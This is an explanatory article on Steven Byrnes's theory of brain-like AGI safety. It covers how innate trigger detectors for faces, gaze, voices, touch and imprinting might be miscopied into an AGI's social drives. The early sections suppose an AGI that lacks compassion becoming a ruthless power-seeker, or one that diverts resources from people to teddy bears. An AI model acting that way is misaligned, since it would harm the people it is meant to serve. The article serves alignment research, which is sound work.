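# Miscopied innate trigger detectors and misdirected social drives in brain-like AGI

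## Brain-like AGI, innate drives and the problem of pointing them at people

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn and make choices by principles similar to those of the human brain. An AGI could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some researchers who expect brain-like AGI to be built propose giving it drives like the ones behind human compassion and the wish for approval. In people, those drives seem to begin with trigger detectors, which are innate circuits that respond to simple cues, such as a face, a voice or a soft touch, by setting off a social reaction. If engineers copy the detectors inexactly, the AGI could end up caring about the wrong beings, or about none.

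Most of the theory comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research. He began publishing it as a series of posts in 2022 and revised the series in January 2026 (*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*). He built the theory largely from other people's neuroscience research, and he describes his account of the social drives as armchair hypothesizing that still needs experimental data.

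### A learner with a slot for its goals

Byrnes classes brain-like AGI as actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a program acts, a piece of code (the reward function) turns the result into a number, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. "Model-based" means that the program also learns to predict its surroundings, so that it can try out a plan in prediction before carrying it out. "Actor-critic" describes a division of labour: the actor proposes what to do, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. In the textbook version, when the agent passes from situation s to situation s′ and collects a reward r, the critic's error is

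δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the critic's estimate of future reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts reward that comes later. A positive δ means that things went better than predicted. The algorithm then raises V(s) and strengthens whatever the actor just did. Some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels this error, as an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk points out, and that parallel did much to bring reinforcement learning into neuroscience.

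Only r in the equation comes from outside the learner, so a small change to the reward function can redirect everything else. Byrnes illustrates this in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing them. It gets better at winning when it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but if the signs are swapped, the same algorithm gets better at losing, which in Reversi amounts to mastering a different game.

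In an animal, innate drives play the role of r. An innate drive is a built-in source of reward or punishment. For example, eating rewards a hungry animal, and injury punishes it. Wanting to get out of debt, by contrast, is a goal that a person develops during life from innate drives and learned knowledge. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would choose its innate drives, and they could choose anything they knew how to write, including a reward for a rising bank balance.

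Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain works this way. When a reader asked Byrnes why anyone thinks it does, he answered that the claim is "definitely controversial" and that much of the dispute is about definitions. The brain does not do reinforcement learning if the term means only the algorithms that machine-learning papers now call by that name, but the claim is much easier to accept if the term covers anything that obeys the law of effect, the old psychological rule that animals repeat what brought them satisfaction.

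### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which does not. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In his account, its connections start out random and its early outputs are useless, but they become useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which supply the innate drives and control some behaviour directly. On this view, people learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts, despite having broadly similar learning machinery, because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

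Each subsystem has its own senses. Byrnes explains why in *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, using the example of a mouse and a bird of prey. A dark blob expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view often means a diving bird, and a mouse that has to learn this by experience may be killed first. So the mouse needs an innate link from the blob to running away. Its visual cortex may well come to represent expanding blobs, but because the cortex learns from scratch, genes can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. The innate link therefore has to start from a separate, simpler visual system, which Byrnes places in the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem.

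This two-part picture is a contested synthesis. Byrnes thinks the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly would probably accept most of it, as would Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who also work between neuroscience and AI. He expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex, and from people who think of evolution as pretraining the cortex. He also concedes that the picture resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which evolution added a new rational brain on top of an old reptilian one. He replies that his picture doesn't depend on that history, because the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems.

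The *Asterisk* contributor, who independently proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific training signals, finds Byrnes's theory promising but "far from validated in its details". As support, the essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if most of the genome's species-specific instructions were for those regions. The finding is consistent with the division, but a brain with some innate modules in its cortex could show the same pattern.

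### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose your friend Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, and you feel a small glow. In Byrnes's scheme the glow is an innate reaction, so the Steering Subsystem must have triggered it. But your brain represents Jun, Xiu, the sentence and its meaning only as patterns of activity in the cortex, which formed during your lifetime. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), the source of this example, compares the store of such patterns to a vast table of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Nothing in the table labels which patterns represent people.

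This is a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols connect with the things they stand for. The preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, last updated in May 2026, still treats it as the main difficulty in explaining social instincts. The genes cannot wire the reaction to the neurons that represent Xiu's good opinion, for the same reason that they cannot wire a mouse's flight to its visual cortex. Saying that the brain learns the connection is not enough, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when its answer is right. Byrnes argues in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that one must also explain where that signal comes from.

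In Byrnes's own proposal, a trigger detector supplies a label when it fires. A supervised learner, which he calls a short-term predictor, learns which concepts were active at that moment, so that those concepts alone can later set off the reaction. Detectors for human faces and voices would thus label the learned concepts of people. No innate detector could pick Xiu's opinion of you out of a sentence, so for such cases Byrnes adds a mechanism for reading other people's feelings through one's own.

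Byrnes acknowledges that the problem depends on assuming the cortex has no built-in concept of a person. If it had one, the genes could attach social reactions to that concept directly, and the crude detectors would matter much less. The evolutionary psychologists' objection is therefore relevant to the whole question of miscopied detectors, as well as to the anatomy.

### Why copy social drives, and why not slavishly

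The first reason to copy these drives is that an AGI would otherwise lack them. Byrnes argues that intelligence does not require them. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world, language and even ethics well enough to answer questions about them, but are not motivated by ethics. A team racing to build a capable machine could leave out compassion without noticing any loss in performance.

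Some people care about others for their own sake, and if Byrnes is right about the brain, some arrangement of innate drives produced that. *Reward Function Design* calls human social instincts an apparent existence proof that reinforcement learning need not produce a ruthless power-seeker. Byrnes has no comparable example for the main alternative, in which designers choose a specific goal and build the AGI to pursue it. The two drives he most wants to borrow are Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's displeasure punishing, and Approval Reward, which does the same when the friend is thinking about oneself.

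Yet in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes warns against "slavishly copying" human social instincts. Some are unwelcome (he names bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst), and the useful ones worked in creatures that grew up in human bodies, in human cultures and at human speed. He wants engineers to understand the mechanisms first, then decide which related mechanisms would suit a machine.

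A faithful copy is unlikely anyway. In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of the series, Byrnes suggests that a realistic hope might be to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of human social intuitions and behaviour. The percentages are a figure of speech borrowed from the Pareto principle. He concludes that one could predict an AGI's conduct by looking at people if it matched them in every respect, but that with any difference, somebody has to work out how each drive combines with experience. He says the textbook on that has yet to be written.

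All of this matters only if AGI is brain-like. Byrnes expects the field to return to reinforcement-learning agents of this kind and describes himself as one of a small group who think so. The essay in *Asterisk* acknowledges that his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are enough to produce AGI.

### How a copying error could change the object

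The concern about miscopied detectors rests on four premises:

1. Social drives start from crude detectors.
2. Learning takes its labels from those detectors.
3. Any copy of the detectors will be inexact.
4. The errors change whom the drive is about, and not only how strong it is.

Byrnes is most confident of the first premise, which he calls "rock-solid" in his own mind. Nearly all animals behave towards members of their own species in ways they behave towards nothing else, so he reasons that something must detect those members. He treats such detectors as rules of thumb. A circuit that evolved because of venomous spiders will also fire at a centipede (a false positive) and fail to fire at an odd-looking venomous spider that keeps still (a false negative). The second premise depends on learning from scratch, so it is open to the same dispute. The third is very likely true, given how little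 anyone knows about the circuits.

The fourth carries most of the weight, and a toy formula, much simpler than anything Byrnes proposes, shows what is at stake. Let the reward from sympathy be

R = w × Σ c(x) f(x)

summed over everything x that the agent is attending to. Here f(x) is how well x seems to be feeling, c(x) is the detector's verdict on whether x counts as someone, and w is the strength of the drive. An error in w gives an AGI that cares too much or too little about the right beings, and engineers could hope to find it and turn a dial. An error in c puts other beings into the sum or takes people out of it, and turning up w then makes the AGI more devoted to whatever c let in.

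The formula leaves out learning, which might repair c. Byrnes thinks that people's concern changes with what they know and the company they keep. Someone who saw bees as automatons may begin to care about them after reading about them or watching friends start to care. So a bad detector at the start does not determine where concern will end up. The main uncertainty in the argument is how much of the detector's error later learning can undo.

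A copy of a detector can go wrong in at least five ways.

- Wrong template: the copy looks for the wrong pattern, or for one that too many things share. Goslings kept from their mother will follow a boot or a box, which suggests that the goose's own template for a parent is very loose.
- Wrong threshold: the pattern is right, but the copy demands too close a match or too poor a one. With a low threshold a face detector accepts a teddy bear; with a high one it might reject a person in a surgical mask.
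- Missing sense: the copy lacks a channel that the original used. People respond to soft touch as well as to faces and voices, and an AGI that learned about people from video would never feel a hand.
- Wrong timing: the detector teaches at the wrong stage of development. Goslings imprint between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes thinks that hardware might run a brain-like algorithm a thousand times faster than a brain, and at that speed a window of three hours by the clock would hold some four months of experience.
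- Missing gate: the detector fires correctly, but nothing confines the learning to the thing that set it off. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. Normally attention jumps to the spider before the fear takes hold in memory. Without that jump, the daydreamer would learn to be afraid of Taylor Swift.

The drive can then go wrong in one of three ways. It may have the wrong object, as when a gosling becomes attached to a boot instead of its mother. It may have too wide or too narrow a range of objects. Byrnes worries about both, since an AGI might divert resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears, or be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. Or the drive may have no object at all, in which case c in the formula is zero for everything and w has no effect. Such an AGI could still understand people very well, because it learns its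 model of the world through prediction, which does not depend on sympathy. Its other drives would determine how it used that understanding.

The same kind of error can lead to different outcomes. A threshold set slightly too high would exclude some people from sympathy, and an even higher one would exclude everyone. A missing sense, such as touch, might do little harm if sight and hearing can replace it, but a great deal if it provided the cue that started the learning.

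## Innate detectors for faces, eyes, voices and touch

An engineer copying the human trigger detectors would need to know what cue each one responds to, how closely a stimulus must match that cue, and whether babies are born with the detector. Most of the evidence comes from newborns, who have had little time to learn about people.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes supposes that the sight, sound, smell or touch of a conspecific (another member of the same species) can switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, the conspecific flag, and that social reactions depend on this signal. Newborn studies can test only part of this, because they record where a baby looks or which sounds it will work to hear. They can show that a baby tells faces from other things, but not that it cares about the person whose face it sees.

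### Faces

In 1975 Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu moved head-shaped boards in an arc in front of 40 newborns, whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a schematic face than to follow scrambled features or a blank outline. The result remained controversial until 1991, when Mark Johnson and colleagues repeated it with babies in their first hour of life. Johnson's group also found that the preference for following faces declined in the second month.

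Johnson and John Morton built a two-process theory on these findings. The first process, Conspec, is a primitive mechanism below the cortex that they defined as containing "structural information concerning the visual characteristics possessed by conspecifics". Three high-contrast blobs, placed like two eyes and a mouth, might be enough to trigger it. The second process, Conlern, is a system in the cortex that learns to recognise faces from what Conspec makes the baby look at.

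This resembles Byrnes's pairing of a trigger detector with a short-term predictor, but Conspec only has to direct the baby's gaze, because a baby who looks at faces more often sees more examples to learn from. Byrnes's detector also has to label those examples. If it fired at a lamp, it would draw attention to the lamp and also label it as a person.

A rival account explains newborns' preference for faces without a face template. It proposes that newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half, perhaps because the part of the retina that covers the upper visual field is more sensitive. Faces fit this description because they have two eyes above one mouth. The review *Face Processing in Early Development* cites an experiment in which newborns preferred top-heavy patterns whether or not they were faces. By three months, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for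 Faces in Infancy*, the preference for top-heavy shapes has disappeared and only the preference for faces remains.

Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, tested the two accounts against each other by reversing light and dark. The study included 105 newborns aged 13 to 168 hours. In the first experiments, each baby saw two head shapes side by side, one with two squares above a single square and the other with the same arrangement upside down. When the squares were black on a white head, the babies looked longer at the upright pattern. When the squares were white on a black head, the preference disappeared, although the pattern was just as top-heavy. Putting a small black square inside each white one, like a pupil, restored the preference, and the babies turned to the upright pattern an average of 17.3 times and to the inverted one 12.1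 times.

Photographs gave similar results. Of 16 newborns, 15 looked longer at a normal upright face than at one with its features upside down, but only 9 of 15 did so when shown negatives of the same photographs. Newborns also preferred a face lit from above to the same face lit from below. Each comparison involved only 12 to 17 babies, and another 44 were excluded from the analysis, mostly because they failed to finish or kept looking to one side.

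A plain top-heavy rule is therefore too simple, but these experiments do not rule out a stricter one that also requires the features to be darker than their background and inside a border. Farroni and colleagues point out that the choice between a top-heavy rule and a face template may hardly matter for a baby. Both do the same job if the top-heavy rule finds faces in the baby's natural surroundings without many false alarms. The choice matters a great deal for an engineer, because two rules that give the same results in a maternity ward could give different ones in a warehouse or on the internet. Few natural objects have a face's pattern of light and shadow, but manufactured objects can have any pattern.

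The preference is also weak. Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, showed 130 newborns, on average 33 hours old, a silent 70-second video with a woman's moving, smiling face on one side and a swinging Newton's cradle on the other. The babies spent 54.75 per cent of their looking time on the face, about a quarter of a standard deviation above an even split (d = 0.26). Girls averaged 58.5 per cent and boys 51.2 per cent, so the boys barely preferred the face. The two halves of the video differed in colour, contrast and kind of motion, so these percentages do not isolate the effect of a face detector. Boys still grow up attached to people, so either a slight bias over many thousands of glances is enough to start the learning, or the learning also depends heavily on other cues.

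There is good evidence that some bias of this kind is innate. *Face detection mechanisms*, a review, cites studies that found it within minutes of birth and even in the womb, and notes that newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also have it. Animals so distantly related to humans probably inherit a very general pattern rather than a template for a human face.

### Eyes

Newborns are also sensitive to where a face is looking. In *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (2002), Farroni and colleagues found that babies two to five days old preferred a face looking straight at them to one looking away. These babies had already had time to see a parent's face many times, so this is weaker evidence of innateness than face tracking in the first hour after birth.

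The cue could be as simple as a dark spot on a light background. The iris and pupil are darker than the white of the eye, which would explain why adding "pupils" to the white squares restored the newborns' preference. A baby using this cue wouldn't have to work out where anyone was looking. But eye sockets are also dark when light comes from above, and the preference for the top-lit face fits that explanation equally well. Farroni and colleagues left the question open and suggested that one mechanism might detect both faces at a distance and eyes close up. They also mention unpublished data in which the preference for direct gaze vanished when the faces were upside down. If that holds, the detector also depends on some part of the face around the eyes.

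Eye contact may also affect what a baby learns. *Cues for Early Social Skills* reports an experiment in which newborns watched a talking face that looked either at them or away, and then saw that face beside a new one. After direct gaze, 10 of 12 looked longer at the familiar face, with averages of 41 seconds for the familiar face and 27 for the new one. After averted gaze, only 4 of 12 did, and the average times did not differ reliably. The sample was small, but the result suggests that newborns seem to remember a face only when it has looked at them. A careless copy of the mechanism might leave out that requirement.

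The age at which infants begin to prefer direct gaze varies. *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* followed infants with a high familial likelihood of autism. At birth they spent about 47 per cent of their looking time on the direct gaze, which amounts to no preference, but at four months they spent 58 per cent. This suggests that a preference missing at birth can still appear months later. Such infants often do not turn out to be autistic, and the comparison does not show how the delay affected them.

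Byrnes thinks eye contact matters most to the wish for approval. Someone who meets your eye is very often thinking about you, and Byrnes argues that the circuit behind compassion responds especially strongly at such moments. An error in detecting gaze might therefore disturb Approval Reward more than Sympathy Reward.

### Voices

Newborns prefer human voices to other sounds and speech to non-speech sounds. They also prefer the sing-song intonation that adults use with babies. Researchers measure this by giving the baby a pacifier wired to a loudspeaker. The baby hears a sound when it sucks hard enough, and it sucks more for sounds it likes.

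A newborn's liking for speech in general might be learned in the womb rather than innate, because a fetus can hear. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer found that babies no more than three days old would adjust their sucking to hear their own mother's voice instead of another woman's. No gene could specify how a particular mother sounds, so those babies must have learned the voice, most likely before birth.

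In 2010, Athena Vouloumanos and colleagues compared infants' responses to nonsense speech, rhesus monkey calls and synthetic sounds. The 30 newborns preferred both speech and monkey calls to synthetic sounds but showed no preference between the two, while the 16 three-month-olds preferred speech. The newborns had presumably never heard a monkey, so their interest in monkey calls cannot have come from experience with those calls. It could still have come from hearing people, if monkey calls share enough of the acoustic qualities of a human voice. In either case, the voice cue at birth is broad enough that another primate's calls can also trigger it.

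Newborns' loose preferences for sounds and for shapes both narrow by about three months of age, which suggests that an engineer would need both an exact copy of the newborn's detector and whatever narrows the preferences. If the narrowing comes from learning in human company, an AGI that spent its first "months" among recordings of monkeys or synthetic speech might narrow its preference towards those instead.

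### Touch

Researchers can describe the cue for touch more exactly than the cues for the other senses. Hairy skin contains C-tactile fibres, thin nerve fibres that conduct slowly and respond to light stroking. In 2009 Line Löken and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the arms of adult volunteers while a machine drew a soft brush across the skin at different speeds. The C-tactile fibres fired most at 1 to 10 centimetres per second, roughly the speed of a caress, and the volunteers rated those speeds the most pleasant. Faster-conducting touch fibres instead fired more as the brush sped up. In 2014 Rochelle Ackerley and colleagues found that C-tactile fibres responded more strongly to a brush at about skin temperature, 32 °C, than to a cooler or warmer one.

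A detector with these settings would pick out a stroking hand fairly well, but the fibres also fired in response to Löken's mechanical brush. The recordings also don't prove that the pleasure is innate. The fibres are inherited, but adults have had a lifetime to associate gentle stroking with people who love them. The evidence from infants starts at a later age than it does for faces. In 2014, Merle Fairhurst and colleagues found that nine-month-olds' heart rates slowed when a brush moved at 3 centimetres per second, but not when it moved ten times faster or slower.

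Harry Harlow's experiments with rhesus monkeys, described in *The Nature of Love* (1958), come closer to showing an innate social reaction. He took infants from their mothers within hours of birth and gave each of them two artificial mothers that gave off warmth, one made of bare wire mesh and the other a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and towelling. Four infants got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one, but all eight spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother. When Harlow frightened the infants with a strange object, they ran to the cloth mother.

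Harlow's result goes beyond the newborn looking studies because the infant monkeys sought comfort from the cloth mother as well as noticing it. A soft surface was enough to direct a powerful social drive at an inanimate object. However, the cloth mother didn't stroke the infants, so they were responding to softness, or to having something to cling to, rather than to the stroking that Löken studied. The two lines of research may therefore concern different detectors.

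One infant monkey arrived before Harlow's workshop had made a face for its cloth mother, so it spent its first six months with a mother whose head was a plain wooden ball. When it later met cloth mothers with painted faces, it kept turning their heads to the blank side. Experience had evidently outweighed any innate preference for faces. A soft surface also didn't provide everything an infant needed, since monkeys that grew up with only artificial mothers behaved abnormally towards other monkeys as adults.

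### The superior colliculus and the visual cortex

If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes holds, an innate face detector must be outside the cortex and have its own visual input. He suggests it is in the superior colliculus, which also directs the eyes, but he is not certain and mentions the neighbouring parabigeminal nucleus as an alternative.

The older argument for a subcortical location is that newborns turn towards faces while their cortex is still immature. *Fast Detector/First Responder* concludes that subcortical structures are very likely in control. But an immature cortex may still be active. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* cites recordings of infants' brain activity by Marco Buiatti and colleagues that point to areas of the cortex as well as the proposed subcortical route. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence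 of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, describe the findings at that age as mixed.

Recordings from monkeys support the colliculus but don't settle the matter. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, found 216 neurons there that responded to pictures. The responses came fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, almost exactly the pattern Morton and Johnson had suggested for Conspec. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, then used line drawings in which the same features formed a face or lay scattered at random, inside outlines that included a star and a square. Neurons in the colliculus preferred the faces whatever the outline. But they did so whether the face was upright or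 upside down, and whether it was dark on light or light on dark, while human newborns are sensitive to both differences. The two monkeys were also adults with long training in telling such drawings apart, so their neurons may not respond as a newborn's would.

Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in Richard Krauzlis's group at the US National Eye Institute, ran a more tightly controlled test, reported in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*. They showed two adult macaques 150 images of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects, with the categories matched for contrast, size and fineness of detail. They recorded from 222 neurons in the colliculus. A preference for faces appeared within 50 milliseconds, whereas the face areas of the cortex usually take 80 to 100. A computer program using only the neurons' firing could tell faces from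 other images with 80 per cent accuracy after 60 milliseconds. In the early response, it could tell upright faces from inverted ones with only 59 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

The researchers then injected a drug that silenced part of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex. The colliculus almost stopped responding to images of any kind, but it should have kept detecting faces if it did so through its own direct connection to the retina. Since no known pathway runs straight from the relay to the colliculus in primates, the signals must normally pass through the cortex, most likely the primary visual cortex (V1).

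Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) report in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* that the drug cut the average visual response of 115 neurons by 98 per cent, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes per second. Bursts of firing linked to eye movements continued as before, so the drug had not simply disabled the colliculus. Silencing V1 directly also removed 95 per cent of the response in a session where the image lay wholly within the blinded area. Movement, flicker and looming shapes did not restore it.

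The mouse's escape circuit in Byrnes's example of the diving bird may be a poor guide to how people detect anything by sight. The great majority of the retina's output cells connect to the colliculus in mice, but only about 5 to 10 per cent do in primates. Katz and colleagues found no sign that the primate connections alone could make the adult colliculus respond to a looming shape.

These findings show that a face detector in the adult colliculus gets its information through the part of the brain that, on Byrnes's theory, has no fixed code for the genes to connect to. They don't show that monkeys learn to detect faces. The theory could still hold if V1's code is simple enough to be predictable. V1 cells respond to edges at particular places and angles, and if these responses develop in much the same way in every brain, an innate rule further along could use them. Yu and colleagues found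 that a model of V1 made of plain edge filters carried enough information to separate faces from other images about 80 per cent of the time, but they had to train the step that read the answer out of the filters. Their model therefore shows that V1 could supply the cue, but not whether a genome could specify the rule for using it.

The direct route from the retina may also work in babies and lose its influence later. Katz and colleagues suggest that these connections may help build the colliculus's map of visual space during development, and note that monkeys with long-standing damage to V1 still have visual responses in the colliculus. Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist outside the project, told The Transmitter (*Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*) that the same experiment in newborn monkeys "would settle this developmental debate". Until someone does it, the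 claim that primates have an innate bias towards faces is much better supported than the claim that an innate subcortical circuit detects faces without help from the cortex.

The colliculus also influences the cortex. When Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2025) silenced the colliculus in *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex*, neurons in one of the cortex's face areas became less selective for faces. That fits the idea of a crude detector assisting a finer one. It also means that the two are less separate than a diagram of two subsystems suggests, and that an engineer who copied only the crude detector would be copying only half of a system whose parts influence each other. Some of the colliculus's neurons do more than detect faces. In *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) found that 10 to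 15 per cent responded differently to different expressions, most of them favouring threat or fear.

### What a copyist would need to know

For faces, an engineer would have to choose between a three-blob template and a stricter top-heavy rule, and nobody knows how closely a pattern must match to trigger the human detector. It is also unclear how long the detector should keep supplying labels. Newborns' tracking of faces declines in the second month, but *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a later version of the two-process theory in which Conspec, the innate face detector, stays active for life. In an AGI, a detector that shut off early would leave learning to continue without its labels, while one that stayed active would keep both correcting the learned concept of a face and introducing errors into it.

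Researchers don't know whether the brain has a separate detector for eyes or whether its face detector merely responds better to dark pupils. An engineer could adjust sensitivity to gaze without also changing which faces trigger a response only if the two detectors are separate. For voices, nobody has identified the acoustic property that human speech and monkey calls share and synthetic sounds lack, or worked out how much of the response comes from listening in the womb. For touch, the effective speed and temperature are known, but not how a pleasant sensation leads to a social reaction. It is also unclear what a machine without skin should use in place of touch.

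Even a perfect copy of each detector would not show how the brain combines them. Suppose an AGI had four detectors that each detected 90 per cent of real people and fired at 5 per cent of other things, with independent errors. If any one detector could raise the conspecific flag, the flag would miss only one person in 10,000 (0.1⁴) but would be raised for about 19 per cent of non-people (1 − 0.95⁴). If all four had to agree, false alarms would almost vanish, but the flag would miss about 34 per cent of people (1 − 0.9⁴). Losing one sense altogether would do little harm under the first rule but would leave the AGI unable to detect anyone under the second.

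Real detectors do not make independent errors, and the brain may well weigh cues in a subtler way. One of Harlow's infant monkeys became attached to a surrogate mother with no face, voice or movement, which is evidence against a rule that requires every cue. It also suggests that the real rule in monkeys tolerates some very large false positives.

Byrnes proposes searching for the flag by finding one detector, such as the one for faces, tracing where its outputs go, and testing each destination in turn. He guesses that the flag belongs to one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, a region often involved in social behaviour. The search could start with the neurons in the macaque colliculus, but they also help to steer the eyes, so many of their connections may be unrelated to caring about others.

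## Imprinting: detectors that take their object from early experience

In filial imprinting, a young animal becomes attached to a parent, or to whatever it meets in the parent's place. Douglas Spalding described it in the nineteenth century, and Konrad Lorenz later made it famous with his geese. Imprinting produces an attachment to one particular thing, unlike a newborn baby's preference for faces, which applies to people in general. Genes can supply a rough template of what to approach. They can also supply a sensitive period, a stretch of early life in which experience fixes what the animal will respond to. But a chick has to learn from experience which hen to follow.

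Byrnes sketches a mechanism for this in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. The trigger detector is a simple image processor in the gosling's midbrain. When it detects anything vaguely like a mother, it trains a short-term predictor to recognize how that thing looks. About 16 hours after hatching, the training stops permanently, and from then on the gosling finds it rewarding to be near anything that matches the learned appearance. Byrnes offers this as practice in thinking about such circuits, and says he hasn't read the literature deeply enough to know if it is correct. Experiments on chicks support his split between a crude detector and a learned predictor, but contradict his claim that the training stops permanently.

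### What chicks prefer before they learn

Before Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed the Conspec theory of human face detection, Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that chicks kept in the dark since hatching would approach a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's presumed ancestor. They then took the fowl apart and showed them the pieces in different positions, and the results suggested that the head and neck attracted the chicks. Later experiments narrowed the cue to the natural arrangement of the eyes and mouth. This template is still loose. According to McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, the same predisposition leads chicks to approach a stuffed duck or polecat, even though polecats prey on chicks.

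Movement attracts chicks too. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) showed animations made only of points of light to newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything before. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved as if they were on the body and limbs of a living animal. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* reports that they showed no preference between a walking hen and a walking cat. Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023), in *A spontaneous gravity prior*, found that chicks also prefer things that move upward to things that move downward. In a farmyard, upward movement is a fair sign that something is alive, but balloons and lifts also move upward.

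Such loose cues work because chicks usually hatch near hens. If the template accepts 19 hens and one polecat, and the chick is equally likely to meet any of them first, it has a 95 per cent chance of approaching a hen. With one hen and 19 polecats, that chance would fall to 5 per cent, because the template accepts both animals. McCabe suggests that the template's breadth may even help, because a chick that has lost its mother can still find another adult to protect it.

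The template also needs something to switch it on. Chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator don't develop the preference for a fowl's head, but handling, light or a hen's call can bring it out, mostly between 10 and 40 hours after hatching. Ducklings develop their normal preference for a mother duck's call only if they have heard duckling calls from inside the egg. Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, report that training on a toy, which moves nothing like an animal, can bring out the preference for living motion, although Vallortigara's chicks showed it without training. An engineer could therefore copy the detector's circuit perfectly and still get a detector that never switches on, because it never receives a jolt or a sound that chicks normally get.

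Removing a small region of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), abolishes learned preferences for boxes and cylinders but only partly abolishes the preference for a stuffed fowl. The template must therefore depend on a different region from the learning. Byrnes places his proposed detector in the optic tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus. However, a marker of neural activity in the tectum showed no difference between chicks that preferred an intact fowl and chicks that preferred a scrambled one. This doesn't rule out the tectum, since the marker could have missed a small or brief response.

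The evidence on movement fits Byrnes's account better. Lorenzi, Nadalin and colleagues (2024), in *Noncortical coding of biological motion in newborn chicks' brain*, found that biological motion activated the preoptic area of the hypothalamus in chicks with no earlier visual experience. Byrnes expects to find the conspecific flag in the corresponding region of mammals. The same area responds more to a live chick than to a rotating stuffed one. No one has yet shown that this activity causes attachment, or that it does anything similar in people.

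### How a chick settles on one object

In a typical experiment, a chick stands in a running wheel facing a rotating, lit-up red box or blue cylinder. Researchers later let it choose between the two and calculate a preference score, the percentage of its approach that goes towards the familiar object. A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that 15 minutes of training produced a preference that lasted at least two days. An hour of training didn't raise the score, but it made the preference harder to disturb. Learning to tell one stuffed fowl from another with similar plumage took four sessions of 50 minutes.

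Chicks' preference for a familiar object changes with exposure. After 15 minutes with a red or yellow object, chicks pressed a pedal to see the other colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. Patrick Bateson modelled this as a liking for the familiar and a liking for slight novelty that grow at different rates. The temporary preference for novelty could help a chick learn to recognise its mother from several angles.

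It must also learn that those angles belong to one hen, and it seems to rely heavily on timing to do so. Chicks that had seen two objects alternate every few seconds had trouble telling them apart later, but chicks that had seen them in half-hour blocks did not. In a nest, views that follow one another quickly usually belong to the same bird, though nothing in the learning rule ensures this.

The memory then needs undisturbed sleep. Chicks that could rest in the dark from 5 to 11 hours after training began had an average preference score of 85. When the experimenters turned the wheel for a minute every half hour during that period and let the chicks rest afterwards, the average was 56, barely different from no preference.

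### How the sensitive period closes

Chicks usually imprint within 24 to 48 hours of hatching, but the sensitive period can last a few more days if nothing suitable appears, according to *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*. Imprinting itself helps to end this period, because once a chick has imprinted on an object, it avoids unfamiliar ones and has less chance to become attached to them.

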